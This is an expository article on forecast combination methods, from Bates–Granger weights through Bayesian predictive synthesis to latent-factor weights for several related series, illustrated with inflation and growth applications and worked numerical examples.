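# Latent-factor synthesis weights: modelling dependence between series when forecasts are combined

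## Combining forecasts, from one series to several

Forecast combination merges several forecasts of the same quantity into one, usually by giving each forecast a weight and adding them up. Statisticians and economists have studied it since the 1960s, and central banks use it for inflation, output and unemployment. The forecasters may be people, institutions or statistical models. Latent-factor synthesis weights are a recent method for when the same forecasters predict several related series, such as economic growth in several countries, so that every forecaster needs a weight for every country. "Synthesis" is the Bayesian term for combination, and "latent" means unobserved. The method builds the weights from a few unobserved quantities that change over time and that all the countries share, so a surprise in one country also changes the weights for the others. *Dynamic Bayesian regression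 quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk* (Kobayashi, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to growth in eighteen countries.

### Two forecasters and one series

Granger (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, traced the modern literature to a 1963 paper in which Barnard compared two ways of forecasting airline traffic, the then new Box–Jenkins method and the older exponential smoothing. Barnard found Box–Jenkins better, but a plain average of the two did better than either. In 1969 J. M. Bates and Clive Granger asked whether a weighted average would do better still.

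*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints the monthly errors in forecasts of passenger miles for 1953. The mean squared error was 196 for exponential smoothing, 188 for Box–Jenkins and 150 for the average of the two forecasts. The gain comes from months when the two methods' errors have opposite signs. In July, one method missed by −24 and the other by +10, so the average missed by only −7. In March, both forecasts were too low, by 18 and 24, and averaging did not help.

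Suppose that both forecasters are right on average, that their errors have variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, and that the errors have correlation $\rho$. Put weight $w$ on forecaster 1 and $1-w$ on forecaster 2. The combined error is then the same weighted average of the two errors, and its variance is

$$w^2\sigma_1^2+(1-w)^2\sigma_2^2+2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2 .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the Bates and Granger weight:

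$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_2^2-\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

If two forecasters have uncorrelated errors with variances 1 and 4, the formula gives $w^*=4/5$, so forecaster 1 gets a weight of 0.8 and forecaster 2 gets 0.2. The combined variance is $0.64\times1+0.04\times4=0.8$, a little better than forecaster 1's variance of 1. Equal weights give $0.25\times1+0.25\times4=1.25$, which is worse than using forecaster 1 alone.

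When two forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation $\rho$, Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, gives the lowest attainable variance as $\sigma^2(1+\rho)/2$, so the gain from combining disappears as the errors become identical. When they are unequally accurate, correlation can make the best weight on the less accurate forecaster negative. With the variances still at 1 and 4, forecaster 2 gets no weight at $\rho=0.5$, and the weights are 1.33 and −0.33 at $\rho=0.8$.

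A negative weight can be useful. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine*, explain that highly correlated forecasters tend to err in the same direction, the less accurate one by more. The truth therefore tends to lie beyond the more accurate forecast, and a good combined forecast falls outside the range of the two. They also warn that the weights are unstable when the correlation is this high. In the example, moving the correlation from 0.8 to 0.9 shifts forecaster 2's weight from −0.33 to −0.57, and a few dozen past errors are too few to estimate a correlation that precisely.

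In practice the variances and the correlation have to come from the record of past errors. Clements shows that this amounts to a regression, and that the regression form invites two relaxations which Granger and Ramanathan proposed in 1984: an intercept, and weights that need not sum to one. For two forecasts $f_{1t}$ and $f_{2t}$ of an outcome $y_t$,

$$y_t=\theta_0+\theta_1f_{1t}+\theta_2f_{2t}+e_t .$$

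The intercept matters more than it may seem to. Clements reworks an example from the 1969 paper, forecasts of an output index for gas, electricity and water from 1950 to 1965. A straight-line trend had a sum of squared errors of 263.3 and an exponential trend 84.4, yet putting a weight of 0.16 on the poor straight-line forecasts brought the sum down to 78.8. The two models were erring in opposite directions, though. Once each forecast was adjusted by the average of its own past errors, the exponential trend alone reached 77.0, and the best weight on the straight line became −0.22. Much of the apparent gain from combining had been a repair of bias. (All these weights use the full sixteen years of errors, so no forecaster could have had them at the time.)

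With $J$ forecasters the formula becomes $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1/(\mathbf 1'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the forecast errors and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. Even four forecasters require estimates of ten variances and covariances. Noise in these estimates is the usual explanation for why equal weights often forecast better than estimated ones.

### Densities and quantiles

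So far each forecast has been a single number, but a density forecast gives a probability distribution for the outcome. The best-known example in economics is the Bank of England's fan chart, which *The Evolution of Forecast Density Combinations in Economics* (Aastveit, Mitchell and colleagues, 2018) uses to introduce the subject. The Bank has published fan charts for growth and inflation every quarter since 1996, with shaded bands meant to contain the outcome 30%, 60% and 90% of the time.

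A quantile forecast gives one point of such a distribution, the value below which the outcome should fall with a stated probability, called the quantile level $\tau$. If the 0.1 quantile of next quarter's growth is −1%, the forecaster sees a one in ten chance of lower growth. Economists who study "growth-at-risk" care mainly about these low quantiles. A set of quantiles at closely spaced levels nearly describes the whole density.

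The oldest way to combine forecast distributions, the linear opinion pool, averages their densities, $p(y)=\sum_j w_j\,p_j(y)$. Another method averages their quantiles level by level. Suppose two forecasters predict growth with normal distributions that each have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, one centred on 0% and the other on 4%. With equal weights, the pool has two humps and a variance of 5, because it adds the disagreement between the forecasters to the uncertainty of each. Averaging quantiles gives a single normal distribution centred on 2% with a variance of 1. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, a review of more than fifty years of work, report that comparisons with equal weights tend to favour averaging quantiles, because the pool is often too spread out. In this example, though, a variance of 1 seems rather small for two forecasters who disagree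 by four points. Bayesian predictive synthesis, the framework to which latent-factor weights belong, is more general than either method, since it uses the forecasters' distributions as inputs to a regression and includes the linear pool as a special case.

### Scoring a distribution

Squared error is unsuitable for scoring a forecast distribution, because the forecast is a curve and the outcome is a single number. Three scores are common in this literature.

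The log score is the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to what happened:

$$\text{LS}_t=\log p_t(y_t).$$

A higher log score is better, and a forecast scores highly when it puts a lot of probability close to the outcome. Wang and colleagues describe how Hall and Mitchell choose the pool's weights to maximise the average log score over the past. In a long enough sample, this brings the pool as close as possible to the true density.

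The quantile loss judges a forecast $q$ of a single quantile:

$$\rho_\tau(y-q)=(y-q)\,\bigl(\tau-\mathbf 1\{y<q\}\bigr),$$

where $\mathbf 1\{y<q\}$ equals 1 if the outcome falls below the forecast and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. At the 0.1 level, each point by which the outcome falls below the forecast costs 0.9, and each point above it costs 0.1, so over many periods the cheapest forecast is one that the outcome undershoots a tenth of the time.

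The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up twice the quantile loss over all levels:

$$\text{CRPS}_t=\int_0^1 2\,\rho_\tau\bigl(y_t-Q_t(\tau)\bigr)\,d\tau ,$$

where $Q_t(\tau)$ is the forecast quantile at level $\tau$. It has the units of the series, lower is better, and for a forecast that puts all its probability on one number it is just the absolute error. Kobayashi and colleagues approximate the integral from nineteen levels, 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. A user who worries most about recessions can multiply the loss at each level by $(1-\tau)^2$ before integrating, which puts the emphasis on the lower tail.

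For example, two forecasts of growth could both be normal distributions centred on 2%, a narrow one with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and a wide one with a standard deviation of 2. Growth could then turn out to be 3%, an ordinary quarter, or −2%, a bad recession.

| | Growth 3%, narrow | Growth 3%, wide | Growth −2%, narrow | Growth −2%, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score (higher is better) | −1.42 | −1.74 | −8.92 | −3.61 |
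| Quantile loss at 0.1 (lower is better) | 0.23 | 0.36 | 2.45 | 1.29 |
| CRPS (lower is better) | 0.60 | 0.66 | 3.44 | 2.91 |

On all three scores, the narrow forecast does better in the ordinary quarter and the wide one does better in the recession, but the scores differ in how much weight they give the recession. The wide forecast's advantage in the recession is about seventeen times the narrow forecast's advantage in the ordinary quarter on the log score, and about nine times on the CRPS. An average log score over a decade can therefore depend largely on one or two quarters, and combination methods may rank differently on the log score and the CRPS.

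### Counting the weights

Now let there be $N$ series. For series $i$ at time $t$ the regression becomes

$$y_{it}=\theta_{i0t}+\sum_{j=1}^{J}\theta_{ijt}f_{ijt}+e_{it},$$

with a separate intercept and a separate weight on each forecaster for every series, all free to change over time. That makes $N(J+1)$ coefficients. The growth application has 18 countries and 4 forecasters, hence 90. It also estimates a separate regression for each of the nineteen quantile levels, since a forecaster who is good on the middle of the distribution may be poor on its tails, and the total comes to 1,710.

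These are the weights for a single quarter. The first sample that Kobayashi and colleagues use for the weights covers 60 quarters, from 1995 to 2009, and contains 1,080 observed growth rates. At one quantile level there are 5,400 coefficients over that period, five for every observation. The data alone cannot determine so many coefficients. The usual remedy is to assume that each quarter's coefficients stay close to the previous quarter's. That helps, but the modeller must still choose how the 90 coefficients move relative to one another. A model that allows any pattern of joint movement needs a $90\times90$ covariance matrix, which has 4,095 distinct entries.

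### Where dependence between series can enter

Growth in Sweden is closely related to growth in Norway, and a combination model can represent this dependence in three places.

Dependence between series can enter through the forecasters' own distributions. A forecaster who models several countries together may supply a joint density, in which a bad draw for one country tends to come with bad draws for the others. Users sometimes need a joint density. A Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *Combining Multivariate Density Forecasts Using Predictive Criteria* (2008), gives the example of a policy-maker who wants the joint probabilities of a target variable and a policy instrument, which separate forecasts of each cannot provide.

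Dependence between series can enter through the weights. If a forecaster's method breaks down, it may well do so in many countries at once, and the right weights on that forecaster then fall in all of them. Latent-factor synthesis weights model dependence in this way.

Series can also depend on each other through the errors that remain after combining. When every forecaster misses a worldwide slump, no weighting of their forecasts can correct the error, and the remaining errors have the same sign across countries. Past errors can help improve forecasts even within one series. In the 1953 airline data, the errors of the averaged forecast had a correlation of about 0.54 from one month to the next, and Liu and Vasnev cut the mean squared error from 150 to 103 by adding half of last month's error to this month's forecast. Kobayashi and colleagues still treat the errors of different countries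 as independent, because a correlation matrix for their type of error distribution makes the computation cumbersome.

A small calculation shows how the three combine. Take two series, one forecaster and no intercept, and suppose that weights, forecast values and errors are independent of one another. Write $m_1,m_2$ for the average weights, $\mu_1,\mu_2$ for the average forecasts, and $c_f$, $c_\theta$ and $c_e$ for the covariance between the two series' forecast values, weights and errors. Then

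$$\operatorname{cov}(y_1,y_2)=m_1m_2\,c_f+(\mu_1\mu_2+c_f)\,c_\theta+c_e .$$

If the forecasts average 2%, with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 between countries, and the weights average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.8, then the forecasters' joint distribution contributes 2 to the covariance between predicted outcomes and the weights contribute about 0.05. Linking the weights therefore does little to make the predicted outcomes move together, unless the weights are very uncertain or the forecasts very large. The case for linking them has to rest mostly on better estimates of the weights.

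### Borrowing strength

Statisticians call this borrowing strength, which means using data on similar cases to improve an estimate for a case with little data of its own. Suppose that a forecaster who has been reliable for years suddenly misses badly in Norway. A single bad quarter there might be bad luck. If the same forecaster also missed badly in Sweden, Canada and Korea, bad luck becomes less plausible, and it makes sense to lower the forecaster's weight in Norway faster than the Norwegian record alone would justify.

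Borrowing evidence from other countries can make a country's weights worse. If the forecaster failed in Korea for reasons peculiar to Korea, using the Korean evidence moves Norway's weight in the wrong direction. Eighteen countries that suffer the same shock in the same quarter also provide much less evidence about a forecaster's quality than eighteen independent countries would. Whether borrowing helps depends on how similar the right weights are across countries and how noisy each country's own estimate would otherwise be.

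Most work on forecast combination does not model dependence between series, because it deals with one series at a time. Wang and colleagues define their subject as combining forecasts of a given series, and they describe the main way of learning weights from data as fitting a separate combining model to each series. They also cover an exception, cross-learning, in which a single combining model trains on many series. Cross-learning did well in the M4 forecasting competition of 100,000 series, where the top three methods all used information from across the data set. But these methods mostly learn which forecaster suits which type of series, from features such as trend or seasonality. They do not usually track related series through time, so a forecast error in one country this quarter does not usually change the weights in another country next quarter.

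## Bayesian predictive synthesis for a single series

Latent-factor synthesis weights belong to a framework in which a decision maker treats other people's forecasts as data. The decision maker might be an economist at a central bank who has her own view of next quarter's inflation and then receives densities from $J$ forecasters. To revise her view with Bayes' rule, she would need a joint probability distribution over inflation and every set of densities the forecasters might have sent, which nobody can write down in full. Bayesian predictive synthesis gives the form her revised view must take when she specifies only a small part of that distribution.

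### The synthesis formula

Write $h_j$ for the density from forecaster $j$ and $\mathcal H$ for the whole set of densities. The decision maker's combined density is

$$p(y\mid\mathcal H)=\int \alpha(y\mid x_1,\dots,x_J)\,\prod_{j=1}^{J}h_j(x_j)\,dx_1\cdots dx_J .$$

Each $x_j$ is a latent forecast value, an unobserved draw from forecaster $j$'s distribution. The synthesis function $\alpha$ is the density the decision maker would hold for the outcome if each forecaster had named a single number, $x_1,\dots,x_J$, with complete certainty. Because the forecasters give distributions instead, the integral averages $\alpha$ over those distributions. A computer can approximate it by repeatedly drawing one number from each forecaster's distribution and then drawing an outcome from $\alpha$ given those numbers.

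McAlinn and West (2017), in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting*, which the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 2019, ask the decision maker for two things in advance: her own prior density $p(y)$, and the product of densities that she expects on average, $m(x)=E\bigl[\prod_j h_j(x_j)\bigr]$. The synthesis function has to be consistent with both:

$$p(y)=\int\alpha(y\mid x)\,m(x)\,dx .$$

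When the forecasts arrive, she keeps $\alpha$ and replaces $m$ with the actual densities. Johnson and West (2018), in *Bayesian Predictive Synthesis with Outcome-Dependent Pools*, identify this step as Jeffrey's rule and repeat Richard Jeffrey's example of a bettor whose horse runs better in mud. Suppose that the horse wins half the time in mud and a fifth of the time on dry ground, and that the bettor puts the chance of rain at 30%. The horse's chance of winning is then 29%. If a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 80%, the bettor adopts that figure, and the horse's chance rises to 44%. The two conditional probabilities, which correspond to $\alpha$, stay the same.

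### Where the formula comes from

The theory began with much simpler problems. Masuda and Irie (2024), in *On the Proofs of the Predictive Synthesis Formula*, trace it to a 1985 paper by Genest and Schervish, in which one expert gives a probability $f$ for one event. The decision maker has her own probability $p$ and expects the expert to say $\mu$ on average. Her revised probability has to average back to $p$ over all the things the expert might say, and this must hold for any distribution of $f$ with mean $\mu$. Only a straight line has that property:

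$$p^*(f)=p+\lambda(f-\mu).$$

In 1992 West and Crosse pointed out that this line equals $P(E\mid f=1)\,f+P(E\mid f=0)\,(1-f)$, which is the synthesis formula for a yes-or-no event. They also extended the result to an expert who gives probabilities for many events. If the events are bins covering the range of a variable such as inflation, the sum over bins becomes an integral as the bins shrink.

The formula for several forecasters who each give a whole density first appeared in work by McAlinn and West, who credited it to the 1992 paper. Masuda and Irie found no proof in that paper or the related ones, and supplied two. The first proof uses induction, adding one forecaster at a time. The second uses the requirement that the rule hold for every prior with the stated averages, including one that makes the forecasters independent, which simplifies the algebra.

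Both proofs assume that the decision maker states only what she expects each forecaster to report, which restricts how the forecasts can be combined. With two forecasters and one event, the general formula contains a term in $f_1f_2$. The average of $f_1f_2$ depends on the covariance of the two reports, which she has not specified, so the revised probability averages back to $p$ in every case only if the coefficient on that term is zero. The remaining formula is a sum with a separate term for each forecaster. A linear pool has that form, but the regression that most applications use does not. The regression requires the fuller condition in McAlinn and West's version, where she states the expected product of the densities and so fixes the average of $f_1f_2$ as well.

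### Independent draws and dependent forecasters

The product $\prod_j h_j(x_j)$ describes how to draw the latent values once the densities are known, and does not assume that the forecasters are independent. Suppose that two economists read the same newspapers and publish similar forecasts year after year. Once the decision maker has both densities, a draw from one gives her no further information about the other. The economists' tendency to agree affects how far she should revise her own forecast when both point the same way, and the synthesis function determines that revision.

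McAlinn and West show that in the normal case the synthesis function is a normal regression with weights $\theta=M^{-1}r$ and residual variance $v=q-r'\theta$. Here $M$ is the covariance matrix that the decision maker expects for the latent values, $r$ is the vector of their covariances with the outcome, and $q$ is her prior variance for the outcome. Suppose there are two forecasters, all the variances are 1, and both covariances with the outcome are 0.6. If the forecasters are uncorrelated, each gets a weight of 0.6, and two forecasts that are both one point higher than expected raise her own forecast by 1.2 points. If their correlation is 0.8, the second forecast mostly repeats the first, so she learns less from the pair. Each forecaster then gets a weight of 0.33, the same two forecasts raise hers by only 0.67 points, and the residual variance is 0.6 instead of 0.28.

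Masuda and Irie note that a decision maker who is certain that the forecasters are independent needs a different rule, because she then has to satisfy the consistency condition only for independent priors.

### The regression and the linear pool compared

With an intercept $\theta_0$ and weights $\theta_j$, the normal synthesis function is

$$\alpha(y\mid x)=N\Bigl(y\;\Big|\;\theta_0+\sum_{j}\theta_jx_j,\;v\Bigr).$$

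If forecaster $j$'s density has mean $a_j$ and variance $H_j$, the combined density has mean $\theta_0+\sum_j\theta_ja_j$ and variance $v+\sum_j\theta_j^2H_j$, whether or not the forecasters' densities are normal.

Suppose one forecaster reports $N(2,\,0.25)$ for inflation and another $N(3,\,1)$, where the second number is the variance. Let the weights be 0.6 and 0.3, the intercept 0.1 and the residual variance 0.2. The combined mean is $0.1+1.2+0.9=2.2$ and the variance is $0.2+0.36\times0.25+0.09\times1=0.38$. A linear pool with weights in the same proportion, 2/3 and 1/3, has mean 2.33 and variance 0.72. Of that variance, 0.5 is the average of the forecasters' own variances and 0.22 comes from the difference between their means.

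A draw from the pool is in effect a draw from one forecaster chosen at random, with all of that forecaster's noise. The regression scales both forecasters' draws down and adds them, so part of the noise cancels. This relies on the draws being independent. If the forecasters tend to miss in the same direction, the residual variance has to compensate for the lost cancellation, and in applications the model estimates that variance from past outcomes.

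The two methods also respond differently when forecasters disagree. In the table, only the second forecaster's mean changes, from 3 to 5. The middle row includes uncertainty about the weights, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each.

| | Mean, forecaster 2 at 3 | Variance, forecaster 2 at 3 | Mean, forecaster 2 at 5 | Variance, forecaster 2 at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, known weights | 2.20 | 0.38 | 2.80 | 0.38 |
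| Regression, uncertain weights | 2.20 | 0.52 | 2.80 | 0.68 |
| Linear pool | 2.33 | 0.72 | 3.00 | 2.50 |

The regression's variance does not depend on how much the forecasts disagree when the weights are known, and if the weights are uncertain it rises only because the forecasts are larger in magnitude. A decision maker who sees disagreement itself as a sign of danger needs a different synthesis function.

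The linear pool is one such function. If $\alpha$ puts probability $w_j$ on the outcome being exactly $x_j$, the integral gives $\sum_jw_jh_j(y)$. Setting each $w_j$ to the probability that model $j$ is the true one, given past data, gives Bayesian model averaging, the standard Bayesian way to combine models. If the decision maker instead chooses the weights to maximise the past log score, the result is Hall and Mitchell's pool. Johnson and West also allow some probability on a baseline density, usually a wide one, for times when all the forecasters do badly. Model averaging has no such baseline because it assumes that one of the models is right.

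### Weights that change over time

The static regression becomes a forecasting method when its coefficients can move. McAlinn and West use a dynamic linear model:

$$y_t=\theta_{0t}+\sum_{j=1}^{J}\theta_{jt}x_{jt}+\nu_t,\qquad \nu_t\sim N(0,v_t),$$

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}+\omega_t,\qquad \omega_t\sim N(0,\,v_tW_t).$$

The second line is a random walk, so the best guess for next quarter's weights is this quarter's weights. The matrix $W_t$ determines how much the weights tend to change each quarter.

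With four forecasters and an intercept, $W_t$ has fifteen distinct entries, and the data contain little information about any of them. A single discount factor $\beta$ replaces all fifteen. Going into quarter $t$, the model divides $C_{t-1}$, the covariance matrix describing uncertainty about the weights after quarter $t-1$, by $\beta$. Because $\beta$ is below 1, this increases the uncertainty and gives the next outcome more influence. In effect, an outcome from $k$ quarters ago counts $\beta^k$ times as much as the latest one. At $\beta=0.95$, an outcome from five years ago has 36% of the influence of the latest one, and at 0.99 it has 82%. McAlinn and West recommend values between 0.9 and 0.99 and warn that low values may help a little at short horizons but do badly at longer ones. A separate discount factor $\delta$ lets the residual variance drift.

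A single update shows how the weights respond to a forecast error. If the coefficients in the example (0.1, 0.6 and 0.3) each have a variance of 0.01 after discounting, and the latent values are 2 and 3, the model predicts 2.2. Inflation turns out to be 3, so the error is 0.8. The variance of the prediction is $0.2+0.01\times(1+4+9)=0.34$. The update adds $0.01/0.34$ times the error to the intercept and $0.01\,x_j/0.34$ times the error to each weight. The intercept rises to 0.12 and the weights to 0.65 and 0.37. Forecaster 1's weight rises even though its value of 2 was too low, because more weight on any positive forecast would have brought the prediction closer to 3. The weights are regression coefficients, so reading them as measures of trust can mislead.

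For the same reason, McAlinn and West do not force the weights to be positive or to sum to one. If every forecast is too high, no weighted average of them can equal the outcome, but adding an intercept or letting the weights sum to less than one can correct the error.

To forecast the next quarter by simulation, the computer draws weights and a residual variance from the current estimates and adds a random-walk step. It then draws one latent value from each forecaster's new density, and finally an outcome from the regression. Thousands of repetitions give the forecast distribution, which need not be normal. Estimating the model also takes simulation, because both the weights and the past latent values are unknown. Kobayashi and colleagues keep this structure but change the synthesis function to suit one quantile at a time. Other work extends the normal version to several series.

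McAlinn and West fit a separate model for each forecast horizon rather than fitting one model to one-quarter forecasts and running it forward. For inflation a year ahead, they use the densities that forecasters issued four quarters before each outcome, so the weights reflect how well each forecaster predicts a year ahead.

### US inflation from 1990 to 2014

McAlinn and West tested the method on quarterly US inflation. They combined forecasts from four small time-series models, all of which used past inflation and two of which also used past interest rates and unemployment. They trained the models on data from 1961 to early 1977 and began estimating the synthesis weights from the second quarter of 1977. The test covered the 100 quarters from 1990 to 2014, with estimates updated each quarter. The comparison methods included Bayesian model averaging, equal-weight pools and a method by Billio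 and colleagues that also lets weights vary over time.

| Mean squared error | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis fitted to that horizon | 0.0512 | 0.3686 |
| One-quarter synthesis run forward | – | 0.4001 |
| Billio and colleagues' method | 0.0571 | 0.4156 |
| Equal-weight linear pool | 0.0575 | 0.4275 |
| Best single model | 0.0598 | 0.4156 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 0.0617 | 0.4882 |

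Synthesis had an error about 10% lower than the best rival's one quarter ahead and 11% lower four quarters ahead. One quarter ahead, its total log score over the 100 quarters was 7.9 higher than the closest competitor's, so it gave the actual outcome about 8% more density in a typical quarter. Four quarters ahead, the one-quarter synthesis model run forward trailed every rival by 60 to 86 points in total log score because its forecasts were too narrow, while the synthesis model fitted to the year-ahead horizon led them all by 80 to 106.

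Much of the gain seems to come from changing the weights over time. By 1990 model averaging had put nearly all its weight on one model, which uses three past values of inflation. The method by Billio and colleagues also settled on that model and then barely changed its weights. Synthesis relied mostly on a different model and sharply reduced the first one's weight during the financial crisis.

The evidence is limited to one series and four similar models, and it uses the revised data available in 2015, which forecasters did not have when the forecasts would have been made. McAlinn and West also tried a range of discount factors and chose their values partly for forecast accuracy, although they report that nearby values lead to the same conclusions.

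### Weights that depend on the outcome

A forecaster may be good at predicting high inflation and poor at predicting low inflation. In 2015 Kapetanios and colleagues proposed the pool $\sum_jw_j(y)h_j(y)$, whose weights depend on the value $y$ being predicted. Johnson and West derive this pool from the synthesis formula by letting the probability of picking forecaster $j$ depend on $x_j$.

The main example uses a bell-shaped weight that peaks where the decision maker trusts the forecaster most, and the remaining weight goes to the baseline. If the bell is centred on 0 with a variance of 1 and a maximum of 0.5, a forecast of $N(1,\,0.1)$ gets a total weight of 30% and a forecast of $N(2,\,0.1)$ gets 8%. The weight on one forecaster can also depend on the other forecasts. One version lowers the weight on a forecaster who is far from the consensus, and another lowers the weight on forecasts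 that agree too closely, to guard against herding.

Johnson and West tested a consensus version of Bayesian predictive synthesis on five-day-ahead forecasts of the euro–dollar exchange rate over the last 130 trading days of 2016. Root mean squared error was 5% higher for an equal-weight pool than for synthesis, and 9% higher for model averaging. The test covers only six months of one exchange rate, so it is weak evidence for a general claim.

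*Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis* (Matano and Irie, 2026) identifies a flaw in the bell-shaped weights. The maximum weights sum to one, so a forecaster can have full weight in one region only if the others have none anywhere. Narrowing a forecaster's bell moves weight to the baseline rather than to a better forecaster. When the baseline is wide, the bells that fit the data best are therefore so broad that the weights are nearly constant. In one example, the true distribution followed forecaster 1's below zero and forecaster 2's above it, so the ideal weights would switch at zero. The best bell-shaped weights improved the expected log score by only 0.001 over constant ones.

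Matano and Irie replace the bell-shaped weights with softmax weights. Each forecaster gets a score that is a linear or quadratic function of its latent value, and its weight is the exponential of that score divided by the sum over all forecasters and the baseline. These weights can switch from one forecaster to another. In a simulation with 1,000 observations and biased forecasters, the linear version had a log score of −1.821, against −2.069 for a constant-weight pool. But the bell-shaped version scored −1.828 with nearly constant weights, so almost all of the improvement came from correcting each forecaster's bias and spread, which both versions do. When the forecasters had no bias to correct, the best softmax version's log score was 0.03 higher than the constant pool's with 1,000 observations and lower with ten. The model treats observations as independent, so its weights do not yet change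 over time.

### Weights that depend on other data

In *Predictive Density Combination Using a Tree-Based Synthesis Function*, Chernis, Hauzenberger and colleagues (2023) keep the regression but question the random walk for the weights. A random walk suits weights that drift slowly, but a decision maker might want to change them abruptly in a recession. They let a regression tree, a sequence of yes-or-no splits, set the expected weight from other data, such as each forecaster's recent errors, the spread of its density, an index of economic uncertainty or the date. In an artificial example, a forecaster whose last squared error was below 1.8 gets a weight of 0.7. Otherwise the weight depends on the forecaster's last CRPS and the date, and can fall slightly below zero.

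Chernis and colleagues tried the method on euro-area growth, with densities from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, and on US inflation, with 56 small models. The synthesis formula needs a density from every forecaster in every period, but professional forecasters don't all take part in every round of the survey. They therefore dropped anyone who missed five quarters in a row, which left 14 forecasters from a panel of over 100, and filled in the remaining gaps. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) addresses this problem for inflation surveys.

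The trees usually beat random-walk weights on the CRPS in both applications. For growth, the point forecasts differed little, and constant weights remained competitive. The advantage was concentrated in a few unusual periods, namely the end of the financial crisis for growth and the surge after the pandemic lockdowns for inflation. Chernis and colleagues compared sixteen versions of their method, and a different one did best in each application, so a forecaster choosing a version in advance should expect smaller gains.

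A single tree almost always did better than a sum of 250 trees, although large sums usually do better when trees predict outcomes directly. Chernis and colleagues take this as evidence that weights fit the data better when they seldom change. The same splits apply to every forecaster, so forecasters with similar records start from the same expected weight. This lets the method borrow strength across forecasters, but it still handles one series at a time.

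## One weight for the whole vector, or separate weights for each series

A decision maker who needs forecasts of inflation, unemployment and interest rates together can give each forecaster one weight for all three series, or a separate weight for each. A single weight leaves each forecaster's joint density intact. Separate weights suit forecasters who are good at one series and poor at another, but they don't specify how the combined forecasts of the three series should move together.

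### Pooling joint densities

The linear pool extends easily from one series to several. If $h_j(y_1,\dots,y_N)$ is forecaster $j$'s joint density for $N$ series, the joint pool is

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_N)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}w_j\,h_j(y_1,\dots,y_N).$$

To draw from this pool, a computer picks forecaster $j$ with probability $w_j$ and takes all $N$ values from that forecaster. If the forecaster expects low interest rates in a recession, the draws that contain a recession also contain low interest rates.

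Separate pools for each series lose this link. Suppose the first of two forecasters has a weight of 0.7 for inflation and 0.4 for unemployment. In at least 30% of draws, the two values must come from different forecasters, and neither forecaster's density describes how one's inflation relates to the other's unemployment. *Prediction Using Several Macroeconomic Models*, by Amisano and Geweke (2012), cites a theorem that McConway proved in 1981. Under mild conditions, the linear pool with one set of weights is the only rule that gives the same density for a series, such as inflation, whether we pool the joint densities and then extract that series or extract it from each forecaster's joint density and then pool.

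Using one set of weights for the whole vector loses some accuracy on each series. *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings* (2024) combines three weather models' forecasts of wind speed at 82 stations. One set of weights, chosen to minimise the energy score (a version of the CRPS for vectors), gave a worse CRPS than weights chosen station by station. But the station-by-station weights did not produce a valid joint distribution.

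Economists usually choose the weights of a joint pool by the joint log score, the log score for the whole vector of outcomes. Hugo Gerard and Kristoffer Nimark did this in *Combining Multivariate Density Forecasts Using Predictive Criteria*, where they forecast Australian output growth, inflation and the central bank's cash rate with three families of models. A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts each variable from recent values of all of them. Their Bayesian version (BVAR) pulls the VAR's many coefficients towards simple values. A factor-augmented VAR (FAVAR) adds a few factors that summarise a large panel of other series. A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model is based on a theory of how households, firms and the central bank behave. They had thirteen models in total, including versions with different numbers of lags and factors, and plain VARs as benchmarks.

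Each model's weight at horizon $h$ is

$$w_{jh}=\frac{L_{jh}}{\sum_k L_{kh}},\qquad L_{jh}=\prod_t h_{jt}(y_{t+h}),$$

where $h_{jt}$ is the joint density that model $j$ issued in quarter $t$, and the product runs over forecasts made from the start of 2001 to 2007. One quarter ahead, the three BVARs had 65% of the weight between them and a plain VAR had another 30%. Eight quarters ahead, a FAVAR with one factor and two lags had 84%. The DSGE model had no weight at any horizon, because its densities were much too wide.

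Gerard and Nimark also computed weights for one variable at a time, and these were far more even. For output growth eight quarters ahead, no model had more than 20% and five had more than 10%. One possible reason for the difference is that the joint score also depends on how well a model predicts the covariances between the variables. To check, they recomputed the joint score with all these covariances set to zero, and the weights barely changed. Instead, the same models tended to do well on all three variables, and the joint score multiplies their advantages. For example, if past forecasts give odds of 3 to 1 for one model over another on each of three unrelated variables, that model's weight is 0.75 for each variable. Its joint odds are 27 to 1, and its joint weight is 0.96.

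The joint weights also did not match the models' ranking by point accuracy. For nearly every variable and horizon, the BVAR with two lags had a smaller root mean squared error than the FAVAR that took 84% of the weight. For output growth eight quarters ahead, the DSGE model had the smallest error of the three. So the score depended heavily on whether a model's stated uncertainty was the right size. Gerard and Nimark could not show that the weighted pool was better than its best member or than equal weights on three models, but they had only 26 forecasts at one quarter ahead and 12 at eight quarters.

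Amisano and Geweke used a much longer record, 184 quarters from 1966 to 2011. They pooled one-quarter-ahead forecasts of seven US series from a dynamic factor model, a DSGE model and a VAR.

| | Total joint log score, 1966–2011 |
|---|---|
| Dynamic factor model | −1083.9 |
| DSGE model | −1097.0 |
| VAR | −1122.4 |
| Bayesian model averaging | −1085.0 |
| Pool, weights re-estimated every quarter | −1043.4 |
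| Pool, equal weights | −1036.7 |
| Pool, best constant weights in hindsight | −1036.6 |

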